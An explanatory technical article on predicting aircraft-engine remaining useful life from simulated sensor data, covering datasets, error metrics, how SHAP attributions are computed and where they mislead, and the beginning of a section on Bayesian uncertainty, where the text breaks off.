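# Explaining AI failure predictions for engines and industrial machines: SHAP attributions and Bayesian uncertainty

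## Predicting machine failure from sensor data

Prognostics is the branch of engineering concerned with estimating when a machine will fail. The estimate is usually given as remaining useful life (RUL), the number of flights, operating cycles or hours left before the machine reaches a defined point of failure. Aircraft engines, gas turbines and hard drives all produce measurements while they run, and machine-learning models can estimate RUL from them. Many of these models are neural networks with ten thousand to several million parameters, so nobody can tell from the arithmetic why a model predicts 40 more flights for one engine and 80 for another. To help engineers judge whether they can act on a prediction, SHAP divides it among the sensor readings behind it, and Bayesian deep learning attaches an uncertainty to it.

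In prognostics, a component can fail without breaking. In a tutorial, NASA (2010) defined prognostics as assessing a component's present health and estimating when it will stop operating within its stated specifications, given the loads and surroundings it will meet. The estimate therefore depends on how the component will be used. If an airline moves an engine from long routes to short ones, the engine's remaining life in flights changes that day, even though its past readings are the same.

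Maintenance engineers distinguish prognostics from detection and diagnosis. Detection establishes that a machine has begun to behave abnormally, and diagnosis establishes which part is at fault and, if possible, what went wrong with it. *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)* (Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz, 2023) treats detection and diagnosis as classification problems, where the answer is a category, and prognosis as a regression problem, where the answer is a number. A model may correctly estimate that an engine has 40 flights left and still contain no usable information about which component is wearing out. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) notes that the internal features of networks that estimate remaining life commonly track that quantity, not the state of any particular part.

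Failure predictions are used in practice to schedule maintenance. *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* (Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of maintenance: corrective maintenance follows a detected fault, preventive maintenance follows a schedule that designers typically set in advance, and predictive maintenance follows a forecast. Airlines spend large sums on maintenance. Henry and colleagues cite figures showing that roughly half of this spending goes to engines and that about one in six signalled faults is closed with no fault found.

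### From readings to a decision

Suppose an engine has completed 150 flights, recorded as in NASA's simulated data. Each flight has left one row of numbers: three operating settings (essentially altitude, speed and throttle) and 21 sensor readings, such as temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. The model takes a window of recent rows, say the latest 30, which contains 30 × 24 = 720 numbers. A preparatory step rescales each column by its average and spread among the training engines, so that a pressure in the hundreds and a ratio near one have comparable scales. The network then uses the 720 numbers to estimate how many flights remain before failure, for instance 41. After flight 151, the window drops its oldest row and adds the new one, and the network produces a new estimate, ideally 40.

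The model learns to predict how many flights an engine has left from engines that have already failed. Their records run to the last flight, so the correct number is known for every window. For example, an engine that failed at flight 192 had 42 flights left at flight 150. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the known values. The test must use other engines, because neighbouring windows from one engine share 29 of their 30 rows, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) describes a typical safeguard, a split of whole engines into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

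Suppose the repair shop has a free slot after 25 flights and another after 60. If the model estimates that an engine has 41 flights left, the planner will choose the earlier slot. If the engine actually had 70 left, the airline loses 45 flights of use. An error of similar size in the other direction has a very different consequence. If the model estimates 65 flights when only 41 remain, the planner will choose the later slot and the engine will reach its limit in service.

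### The simulated fleets

Most published results are based on simulated engines. C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) is a NASA program that simulates a large turbofan. A fan draws in air, a low-pressure and a high-pressure compressor squeeze part of it, a burner heats it, and the hot gas drives two turbines that turn the compressors and the fan. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) used C-MAPSS to simulate engines wearing out. The simulation gave each engine a random amount of initial wear, imposed an exponentially growing loss of flow and efficiency on a module, and recorded the resulting sensor readings. A health index, defined as the smallest of several operating margins, fell as the damage grew, and the engine failed when the index reached zero.

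NASA's catalogue entry, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, describes four subsets, which differ in flight conditions and fault types.

| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | one (sea level) | high-pressure compressor |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | six | high-pressure compressor |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | one (sea level) | high-pressure compressor, fan |
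| FD004 | 249 | 248 | six | high-pressure compressor, fan |

The table's two FD004 counts follow Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*; the catalogue has them the other way round. Training records run to failure, while test records stop at some earlier flight and the model must predict how many flights remain. Six operating conditions make the task harder because a change of altitude or throttle also changes the sensor readings, and can hide the slower drift caused by wear. Of the forty publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed in 2014, 22 used FD001, one of the easier subsets, and no more than four used any one of the others.

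N-CMAPSS is the later and larger collection. In *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) fed the simulator flight profiles recorded on a commercial jet, so each flight has a continuous trace through climb, cruise and descent instead of a single row of data. The collection contains 128 engines in eight sets, with seven failure modes. Damage can affect the flow or efficiency of the fan, both compressors and both turbines. The inputs are four variables describing the flight and 14 measured signals.

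In the original C-MAPSS data, a fault's starting time is unrelated to how the engine has flown, so a model can forecast how a fault grows but not when it will start. In N-CMAPSS, a fault begins once a component has absorbed more energy than it can withstand. Among three engines that Arias Chao and colleagues plot, the one on long flights began to degrade abnormally at cycle 19, the one on medium flights at cycle 24 and the one on short flights at cycle 36.

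Real records that follow a machine from the first sign of a fault to failure are scarce. Critical machines rarely fail, and operators replace parts early to prevent failures. Arias Chao and colleagues add that manufacturers and airlines have been reluctant to share data on the failures they do see because of the legal implications. Ramasso and Saxena point out that real data often show faults at various degrees of severity, but not the whole progression to failure. A model that estimates remaining life needs that whole progression for its labels.

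The simulation provides complete paths to failure, but it differs from real engine operation in several ways. N-CMAPSS engines age at an accelerated rate and last at most about a hundred cycles, while real engines last for thousands. The simulation includes only faults that reduce flow or efficiency, which leaves out those an engineer would detect with a vibration sensor or by finding metal debris in the oil. It represents maintenance between flights only as random noise. Every simulated engine also fails, whereas Henry and colleagues stress that a real fleet consists largely of engines that have not failed yet or that somebody repaired in time. A model trained on N-CMAPSS has no example of a worn engine that a mechanic restored or whose condition stabilized, so nothing in its training would lead it to stop lowering its estimate of remaining life.

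### Labels and scores

An engine at flight 10 of 250 has 240 flights left, but its sensors read much as they will at flight 60. Asking a network to tell the two apart would be asking it to fit noise. Researchers therefore usually replace the true figure during early life with a constant, the cap, so that the label is

label = min(true RUL, 125).

The label stays at 125 until the engine has 125 flights left, then falls by one per flight to zero. The value of 125 is a convention with little justification. *Hybrid quantum recurrent neural network for remaining useful life prediction* (2025) derives it from the shortest training run, which lasted 128 cycles, while one of the winning entries in the 2008 competition on C-MAPSS data used 130. A model trained this way cannot distinguish a new engine from one with 130 flights left, so a prediction near 125 means "125 or more".

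There is no standard cap on remaining useful life for N-CMAPSS. *CruiseBench* (Cheng and Miao, 2026) lists the settings of fifteen earlier studies. One used a cap of 65, another used 120, a third used no early cap, and eleven did not state a value. *CruiseBench* calculates a separate cap for each data set from the point at which simulated damage reaches 5% of its final size, and gets values between 28 and 43.

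These choices matter because of how researchers measure error. The standard measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE). For m predictions it is

RMSE = √[ (1/m) × Σ (predicted − true)² ],

in the same unit as the predictions. Squaring gives large misses extra weight: errors of 5, 5 and 20 flights have an average size of 10 but an RMSE of 12.2.

If an engine has 200 flights left and a model predicts 125, the error is zero with a cap of 125, 5 with a cap of 130, and 75 with no cap. The cap also strongly affects the error over a whole test set. If the labels are spread evenly between zero and the cap, always predicting half the cap, without using the sensors, gives an RMSE of the cap divided by √12. This is 36 cycles for a cap of 125 and 11 cycles for a cap of 38. An RMSE of 11 could therefore come from a good model if the cap is 125, but a cap of 38 makes it achievable without any sensor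 data. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that capping lowers their reported error and favours their model in comparisons with uncapped studies.

Even under a single cap, an overall error figure can mislead. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports an RMSE on FD001 of 16.22 cycles overall, but 5.14 for engines with at most 30 cycles left and 18.95 for those with more than 80. The overall figure is close to the error for engines that are not yet candidates for removal.

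RMSE also treats early and late errors alike, which the repair-shop example shows to be wrong for engines. NASA's competition score does not. Let d be the predicted life minus the true life, so that a negative d means a prediction of failure too early and a positive d one too late. Each engine then adds to the score

exp(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative, and exp(d/10) − 1 otherwise.

A perfect prediction has a penalty of zero. A prediction 20 cycles too early has a penalty of exp(20/13) − 1, or about 3.7, compared with exp(2) − 1, or about 6.4, for one 20 cycles too late. The gap widens quickly as the error grows, and at 40 cycles the penalties are about 21 and 54.

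The exponential makes the score sensitive to large errors. A single engine with an estimate 60 cycles too late adds about 402, as much as 63 engines that are each 20 cycles late. Ramasso and Saxena warn that the score is a sum, not an average, so a larger test set produces a larger score from the same model. (Arias Chao and colleagues print the formula without the −1, so even a perfect prediction adds one.) Models can also rank differently under different measures. In the final round of the 2008 competition, the entry that came sixth by this score had a smaller mean squared error than the fourth and the fifth. Which of these models is better for a particular airline depends on how much a late removal costs compared with an early one, and neither formula includes those costs.

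### Why this number, and how sure

However accurate the model is, an engineer who sees an estimate of 41 remaining flights will still want to know why it predicted 41 and how uncertain the estimate is.

SHAP helps explain why the model made its prediction. It starts from a reference prediction, such as the average for a group of comparison engines. It then divides the difference between that reference and the predicted 41 among the sensor readings, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff.

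Bayesian deep learning estimates how uncertain a prediction of a machine's remaining life is. It replaces the network's fixed weights with probability distributions, so the network outputs a range of possible remaining lifetimes with a probability for each. An engineer can then distinguish a prediction of 41 ± 4 from one of 41 ± 25.

Researchers concentrated on accuracy first and took up explanation and uncertainty late. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that a significant share of the machine-learning studies in their review reported no uncertainty. Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, call this a major drawback for critical systems, especially because neural networks tend to be overconfident. Neither technique can replace the other. SHAP divides an estimate among the sensors in the same way whether the estimate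 is correct or badly wrong, and a narrow range of predicted lifetimes doesn't show a mechanic where to look for the fault.

People use the word "explanation" for at least three things. It can mean what the model used to reach its prediction. It can mean what statistically accompanies wear in a fleet of engines, whether or not the model uses it. Or it can mean what physically caused the engine to deteriorate, which is usually what a mechanic wants to know.

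The sensor a model relies on most may not be near the fault. When a high-pressure compressor wears and loses efficiency, for example, the air leaves it hotter, the engine burns more fuel for the same thrust, and the gas behind the turbines heats up. Because these readings drift together, a network that can predict failure from one of them may rely on the temperature behind the turbines. An accurate attribution will then give nearly all the credit to that temperature and almost none to the compressor's outlet temperature or the fuel flow, although both track the wear just as closely. A mechanic who assumed the fault was near the sensor with the most credit would open up the turbine instead of the compressor.

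SHAP values describe what the model used to make its prediction. In *Explainable Predictive Maintenance is Not Enough*, Kundu and Hoque use the term "fidelity" for whether the features an explanation highlights are the ones that most influence the model's prediction. One can test fidelity by changing an input and observing the output, without knowing anything about engines. Showing that a feature accompanies wear requires statistics from many machines, and showing what caused a fault requires inspecting the inside of the engine or introducing the fault deliberately.

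In simulated fleets, the damage behind each failure is known because it was put there deliberately, so explanations can be checked against it. The simulator calculates every sensor reading from the flight conditions and the hidden health of the components, which means the readings are effects of wear, not causes of it. Inferring the wear from the readings is hard even in principle because, as Henry and colleagues point out, an engine provides fewer independent measurements than the ten health figures that describe its five components. Different patterns of damage can produce nearly the same readings, and a model that receives only sensor data may estimate the remaining life correctly without distinguishing between them.

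## How SHAP divides a life estimate among sensors

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members when the amount each one adds can depend on who is already there. For example, in a workshop with one torque wrench, the second mechanic adds less than the first. Under Shapley's rule, members join one at a time, and each receives the increase in earnings when they join, averaged over every possible order of joining.

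Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to machine-learning models and called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Sensor readings take the place of the members, and the prediction takes the place of the earnings. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the readings in the set S are available. With n readings, the SHAP value of reading i is

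φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out reading i, and |S| is the number of readings in S. The second bracket is the change in output when reading i becomes available. The first is the fraction of all joining orders in which exactly the readings in S come before i. With two readings, there are two orders and each counts for half.

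When no reading is available, v is the baseline, the average prediction over a set of comparison machines called the background data. When all are available, v is the prediction itself. In any one joining order the changes lead from the baseline to the prediction, so the averaged changes have the same total:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = prediction − baseline.

If the comparison engines have an average life estimate of 90 flights and this engine's estimate is 41, this engine's SHAP values add up to −49. A sensor with a value of −20 accounts for 20 flights of that difference.

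Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties. The first is that an absent input gets zero. The second, consistency, is that if the model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other inputs are available, that input's share does not fall.

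This uniqueness holds only after somebody has chosen v. A network trained on 24 columns cannot run on 23, so something has to stand in for a missing reading. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, describe this as often the most consequential choice in the whole calculation. There are two main options:

- Interventional SHAP fills the gap with readings from the background engines, whatever the available readings are.
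- Conditional SHAP averages only over engines that match the available readings, so v(S) is the expected prediction given those readings.

Suppose the exhaust temperature is high and the fuel flow is missing. Interventional SHAP fills in fuel flows from all the background engines, including new ones, while conditional SHAP uses only fuel flows from engines running equally hot. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, and wear in an engine changes many readings at once.

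### Two sensors that always move together

Consider an invented engine with two sensors. Their scale puts the average comparison engine at 0, and higher readings mean more wear. As long as both sensors work, they always show the same number. The model is

f = 100 − 10x₁,

which never reads sensor 2. This engine has x₁ = x₂ = 3, so the model predicts 70 flights. The baseline is 100, which leaves −30 to divide.

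Under interventional SHAP, sensor 1 alone brings the output to 70. With sensor 2 alone, the value for sensor 1 comes from the background data, where it averages 0, and the output stays at 100. Sensor 1 therefore lowers the output by 30 whether it is added first or second, and sensor 2 never changes it, so the SHAP values are −30 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2.

Conditional SHAP gives a different answer because a reading of 3 on sensor 2 implies a reading of 3 on sensor 1. Knowing sensor 2 alone is therefore enough to bring the expected output to 70. The sensor added first gets the full −30 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each sensor gets −15, even though the model never uses sensor 2.

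Suppose a second team trains the model g = 100 − 5x₁ − 5x₂. It makes the same predictions as f for every engine with working sensors, so no accuracy test on such engines could distinguish the two models. The interventional values for g are −15 and −15, which differ from those for f. The conditional values are −15 and −15 for both models.

The difference between f and g matters when a sensor fails. If sensor 1 drifts to 6 while the engine's actual wear and sensor 2's reading stay at 3, the estimate should still be 70, but f gives 40 and g gives 55. The interventional values for f are −60 for sensor 1 and 0 for sensor 2, which show that f depends entirely on the faulty sensor. They do not show that the sensor is faulty, because f would get the same values for an engine so worn that both sensors correctly read 6. An engineer has to notice that the two sensors disagree, and SHAP then shows how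 much of the estimate depends on the suspect one.

The attributions depend on the background, meaning the set of comparison engines, as well as on the model. If the comparison engines are in mid-life with an average reading of 2, f predicts 80 for them on average. The prediction for this engine is still 70, so the total to divide shrinks from −30 to −10.

| Model and situation | Prediction | Baseline | Interventional values (sensors 1, 2) | Conditional values (sensors 1, 2) |
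|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, both sensors at 3 | 70 | 100 | −30, 0 | −15, −15 |
| g, both sensors at 3 | 70 | 100 | −15, −15 | −15, −15 |
| f, background moved to 2 | 70 | 80 | −10, 0 | −5, −5 |
| f, sensor 1 drifts to 6 | 40 | 100 | −60, 0 | −45, −15 |
| g, sensor 1 drifts to 6 | 55 | 100 | −30, −15 | −37.5, −7.5 |

### Choosing the comparison engines

Sensor 1 lowers this engine's life estimate by 30 flights compared with an average engine and by 10 compared with one in mid-life. Both figures are correct because they use different baselines. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) interpret SHAP values as explaining why a model made this prediction rather than the average one. They add that an average prediction may not correspond to any case that actually occurs, which can make it an odd baseline.

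The choice of background engines depends on what the engineer wants to know. If the background mixes flights at six operating conditions, SHAP may attribute part of the difference between one flight's estimate and the average to altitude and throttle. If the background flights were all at the same altitude and throttle as that flight, SHAP would attribute more of the difference to wear. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) similarly selects background records that resemble each anomaly. But if the background engines were also as worn as the engine being explained, there would be almost no difference left to explain.

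A common way to save computing time is to condense the background into a few cluster centres with the K-means algorithm. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that this changes the quantity being estimated, because the reference is now a different set of machines. More computation with the same cluster centres would not recover the original values. *RelShap* (2026) reports that taking the background from the training data or from all the data makes a negligible difference, provided the two have similar distributions. The distributions may differ if an airline has changed its routes since the model was trained.

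### Computing the values

The exact formula requires v for every subset of the readings. For 24 columns there are 16.8 million subsets, and for a window of 720 numbers the count has 217 digits. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Practical methods therefore sample the subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model.

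KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It proceeds in three steps:

1. It draws a sample of subsets.
2. For each subset it combines this engine's available readings with background values for the rest, runs the model and averages the outputs.
3. It fits a linear formula to these averages, with one on/off variable per reading. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values.

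The fit gives a subset with k of the n readings the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. For n = 24, the weight is about 0.04 when one reading is available and 0.00000006 when twelve are. Small and nearly complete subsets count most because they come closest to showing one reading's effect in isolation. If the fit used all subsets, it would return the Shapley values exactly. With a sample, the answer varies somewhat from run to run. The cost also adds up: 2,000 subsets and 100 background engines require 200,000 runs of the model to explain one prediction.

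Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average. This average is hard to estimate, so KernelSHAP treats the readings as independent and in practice computes interventional values. For a linear model, each value is the coefficient times the difference between the reading and its background average. In the example, that is −10 × (3 − 0) = −30.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. A tree reaches a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether a temperature exceeds some limit. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP follows the engine's own branch when the reading being tested is available. When the reading is missing, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. Kumar and colleagues class this version as conditional, but note that it gives no credit to inputs that the trees never use. If the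 model were a tree that used only sensor 1, this version would therefore not give sensor 2 its −15. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that it is the default in recent releases. Two engine studies that both used TreeSHAP may therefore have computed different quantities.

For neural networks there are methods that use the network's internal calculations. Deep SHAP compares each unit's activity for this engine with its activity for a reference, then passes the differences backwards through the layers to the inputs. This is fast, but it replaces the non-linear parts of the network with linear approximations. Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the engine's readings in a straight line and adds up the slope of the output along the way:

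attribution of reading i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα,

where x′ is the reference. GradientSHAP averages such attributions over references drawn from the background.

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the prediction minus the baseline, but they are not always Shapley values. For example, suppose f = x₁ × x₂², the reference is zero and both readings are 1. The output is zero if either reading is set to its reference, so each reading has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, because the output is more sensitive to x₂ along the straight line from the reference to the readings. A bar chart labelled "SHAP" may show any of these quantities. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the value function and the reference along with the attributions.

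### From single readings to segments of time

The network that Solís-Martín and colleagues explained takes 20 signals over 160 time steps, or 3,200 numbers. Replacing a single number changes little, since its neighbours carry almost the same information, and creates a jump in the signal that no engine would produce. They therefore divided each signal into segments and treated each segment as a single input to SHAP. They tried segments of equal length and segments with boundaries chosen to keep the readings in each one as close as possible to their average.

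They also tried five replacements for a missing segment: zeros, ones, the segment's own average, and two kinds of random noise. The choice can change the explanation greatly. If wear has raised a temperature to a steady high level, replacing the segment with its own average keeps that level, so the model's output barely changes and the temperature gets almost no credit. Zeros remove the high level, but they represent a typical engine only if the data are scaled so that zero is the average.

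*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) also groups signals. It measures the dependence between each pair of signals, clusters the related ones, and splits each cluster into blocks of time where its statistical behaviour changes. When a block is left out, average values from the background data replace it. A block's SHAP value can show, for example, that a group of temperatures over the last ten flights lowered the estimate, but not which temperature did so.

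### Inputs that no engine could produce

Interventional SHAP mixes readings from different engines. To test the effect of fuel flow, it may combine a worn engine's fuel flow with a new engine's exhaust temperature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third input alone almost always breaks that rule. Such combinations never appear in the model's training data, but its predictions for them still affect the explanation.

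This effect can be large, as the two-sensor engine shows. A third model, k = 100 + 10x₁ − 20x₂, also predicts 70 when both sensors read 3, and it agrees with f and g on every engine with working sensors. Its interventional values are +30 and −60, so sensor 1 appears to lengthen the engine's life, although its reading rises with wear. This accurately describes what k computes, but anyone who took it as information about wear would get the direction wrong. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved fairly on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations looked fair.

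One remedy is to account for the dependence between readings. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) extended KernelSHAP to do this and warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. The conditional SHAP values are −15 and −15 for all three models, f, g and k.

Conditional SHAP requires estimating how every subset of readings relates to the rest, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies as its disadvantage. The values also depend on which sensors the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a third sensor that moves with the other two, the conditional values for f become −10 for each sensor, although the model and its prediction are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues show that when inputs interact, adding a redundant input can also change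 the shares of inputs unrelated to it.

Aas and colleagues also propose explaining a prediction by groups of dependent inputs. If the two sensors are treated as one group, that group gets −30 for f, g and k under both interventional and conditional SHAP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that group attributions can succeed where attributions to single inputs fail, even for very simple functions with just one correlated group. A group value is less useful for finding a bad sensor, because it cannot show that f depends on sensor 1 alone.

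Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject the conditional approach. In their example, two inputs are identical but the function uses only one, and they consider any credit given to the other an error. They argue that KernelSHAP's approximation of the conditional average is itself the right definition, and that attempts to bring it closer to that average make it worse.

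Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) respond in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose, and they tested this in two experiments. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default. They replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with the inputs that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. In the second, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a model that picks a few inputs out of each correlated group, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

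An engineer who wants to know how a sensor failure would change a model's predictions needs interventional SHAP values. Conditional values are more useful for finding signals that accompany wear, whether or not the model uses them, but their usefulness for this depends on how well the analyst has estimated the relationships between the sensors.

### What "intervention" means here

In "interventional" SHAP, the intervention changes the model's inputs, so the result is not a claim about causes in the machine. Janzing and colleagues make this distinction by separating an object's true properties from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A SHAP value of −30 for exhaust temperature describes how the model's estimate changes when the measured temperature replaces the background temperature. It does not mean that cooling the exhaust would give the engine 30 more flights.

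An input with no connection to wear can have a large SHAP value. Suppose pilots choose the throttle setting without regard to the engine's condition. A given exhaust temperature still indicates more wear at low throttle than at high throttle, so an accurate model has to account for the throttle setting when it uses the temperature. SHAP then attributes part of the prediction to the throttle, even though the throttle didn't cause any wear. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses misleading associations of this kind. Its method combines the data with knowledge of what causes what, and intervenes on the other inputs instead of conditioning on their observed values.

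*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents another method, which splits an input's effect on the prediction into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. Both methods need causal knowledge that the sensor data do not contain. Engines pose a further problem because the main cause of the changing readings is hidden wear, which is not among the inputs.

### Relevant inputs with a score of zero

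Another line of criticism uses models small enough to check by hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a tree with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1. The case to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 1. Because x₁ = 1 determines the output regardless of x₂, they call x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

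If all four combinations are equally common, the baseline is 0.75. Input 1 alone gives 1, input 2 alone gives 1.25 and both together give 1. The SHAP values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0,

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

In a two-input example, SHAP can give all the credit to one input even though the other determines the output. Switching between interventional and conditional SHAP does not help, because the inputs are independent and both methods give the same values. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva proved that true-or-false functions with this defect exist for any number of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues also present continuous functions with the same defect, which is relevant here because engine models have continuous outputs.

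How serious this problem is depends on what a reader expects a SHAP value to mean. SHAP divides the output's difference from a baseline among the inputs, whereas relevance concerns which inputs guarantee the output. Input 1 gets a zero because SHAP averages +0.25 and −0.25, as the input raises the output when it joins first and lowers it when it joins second. The values also depend on the background. If the only comparison case is x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, they become −0.5 and 0, which agrees with the inputs' relevance. Still, the example shows that a SHAP score of zero does not prove that a sensor is unimportant, although it is commonly read that way.

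In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley's formula itself is flawed because it includes some sets of inputs that should not count when assigning importance. Létoffé and colleagues instead keep the formula and replace v. In their corrected SHAP scores, v(S) is 1 if holding the inputs in S at their present values guarantees the same prediction, within a chosen tolerance, and 0 otherwise. With this v, the scores are 1 and 0 for the tree above and for f in the two-sensor example, and ½ and ½ for g.

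For remaining life, the corrected scores no longer add up to a number of flights. They also have no sign, so you cannot tell from them whether a reading shortened or lengthened the estimate. Checking whether a set of inputs guarantees a prediction is also hard for a complex network. The tool nuSHAP, which computes corrected scores, can check this on a sample of inputs instead, but then the guarantee covers only that sample.

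Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP tool on ten sets of tabular data and one of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two tools' rankings of inputs agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top few inputs. Average agreement was 0.84 on the small iris flower data set, much lower on most others and about zero on the digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the tools therefore fits some data sets better than others. All the models were classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how often the rankings would differ for estimates of engine life.

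### What a score implies about the model's behaviour

A maintenance engineer can't infer from a positive SHAP value that a higher reading would raise the estimate. Even in the simple model f, an engine with a reading of −2 gets an estimate of 120 and a SHAP value of +20, but raising the reading would lower the estimate. Kumar and colleagues give a non-linear example, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the SHAP value is +2, but moving x in either direction lowers the output.

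Kumar and colleagues also show that SHAP reveals little about models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the expected product is zero until every input is known, so SHAP gives each input an equal share. For example, readings of 0.1 and 10 multiply to 1, and each receives 0.5 even though one is 100 times the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes such cases. Its result covers SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution must depend only on its own function. If the model class is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, the attribution alone cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing about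 how the model responds to a small change in one reading.

The proof works because the baseline depends on the model's behaviour far from the engine in question. One can choose any local response, rising or falling, and then adjust the model elsewhere to give the reading any attribution. Two models can therefore have the same SHAP value but opposite local responses. Bilodeau and colleagues found that even in a very simple family of one-input functions, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope between a quarter and a half of the time.

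This is a worst case over all the models a network could represent, and training might produce better-behaved ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that, for n inputs, the SHAP values give n equations about 2ⁿ − 1 unknown averages, so they reveal little unless the model class is already restricted. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. On simple tabular data, local methods such as the plain gradient could do better.

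They recommend testing the model directly. To learn how an estimate responds to exhaust temperature, an engineer can vary the temperature over a plausible range, run the model at each value and plot the results. For one or two sensors, this takes far fewer runs than KernelSHAP. Changing one reading alone can still produce combinations that no engine would show, so the engineer may have to change related readings too.

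Retraining can also reverse the ranking of the sensors. A network trained on the two-sensor engine could settle on f = 100 − 10x₁ or, from a different random start, on the equally accurate f = 100 − 10x₂. The interventional values for these two models rank the sensors in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such interchangeable inputs can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. The proof was checked with the proof software Lean. In the paper's survey of 77 public data sets, 68% had unstable rankings. Conditional SHAP does not avoid the problem when the inputs have equal causal effects.

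Their remedy is to train many models and average the SHAP values, which reduced reversals to below 1% with at least 25 models. Averaging the two versions of the network above gives each sensor −15. But these averages describe the whole set of models. If an airline uses only the version that reads sensor 1, a fault in that sensor would affect the entire estimate, which the equal averages don't show.

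## Bayesian uncertainty tested on simulated flights

Two copies of a network trained from different random starts can rank an engine's sensors differently and give different estimates of its remaining life. One might estimate 44 flights and the other 36. Bayesian deep learning uses such differences to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. It also accounts for the variation that would remain even if the model were exactly right, because two engines with the same readings can fail on different flights. The result is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every possible remaining life.

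### How a network produces a distribution

The simplest method gives the network a second output. For each window of readings it produces a mean μ and a variance σ², which together define a normal distribution of remaining life. Such a network is called heteroscedastic, meaning that the spread varies with the input. Its weights are ordinary fixed numbers, and nobody has to supply correct answers for the variance. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood,

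NLL = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ² + constant,

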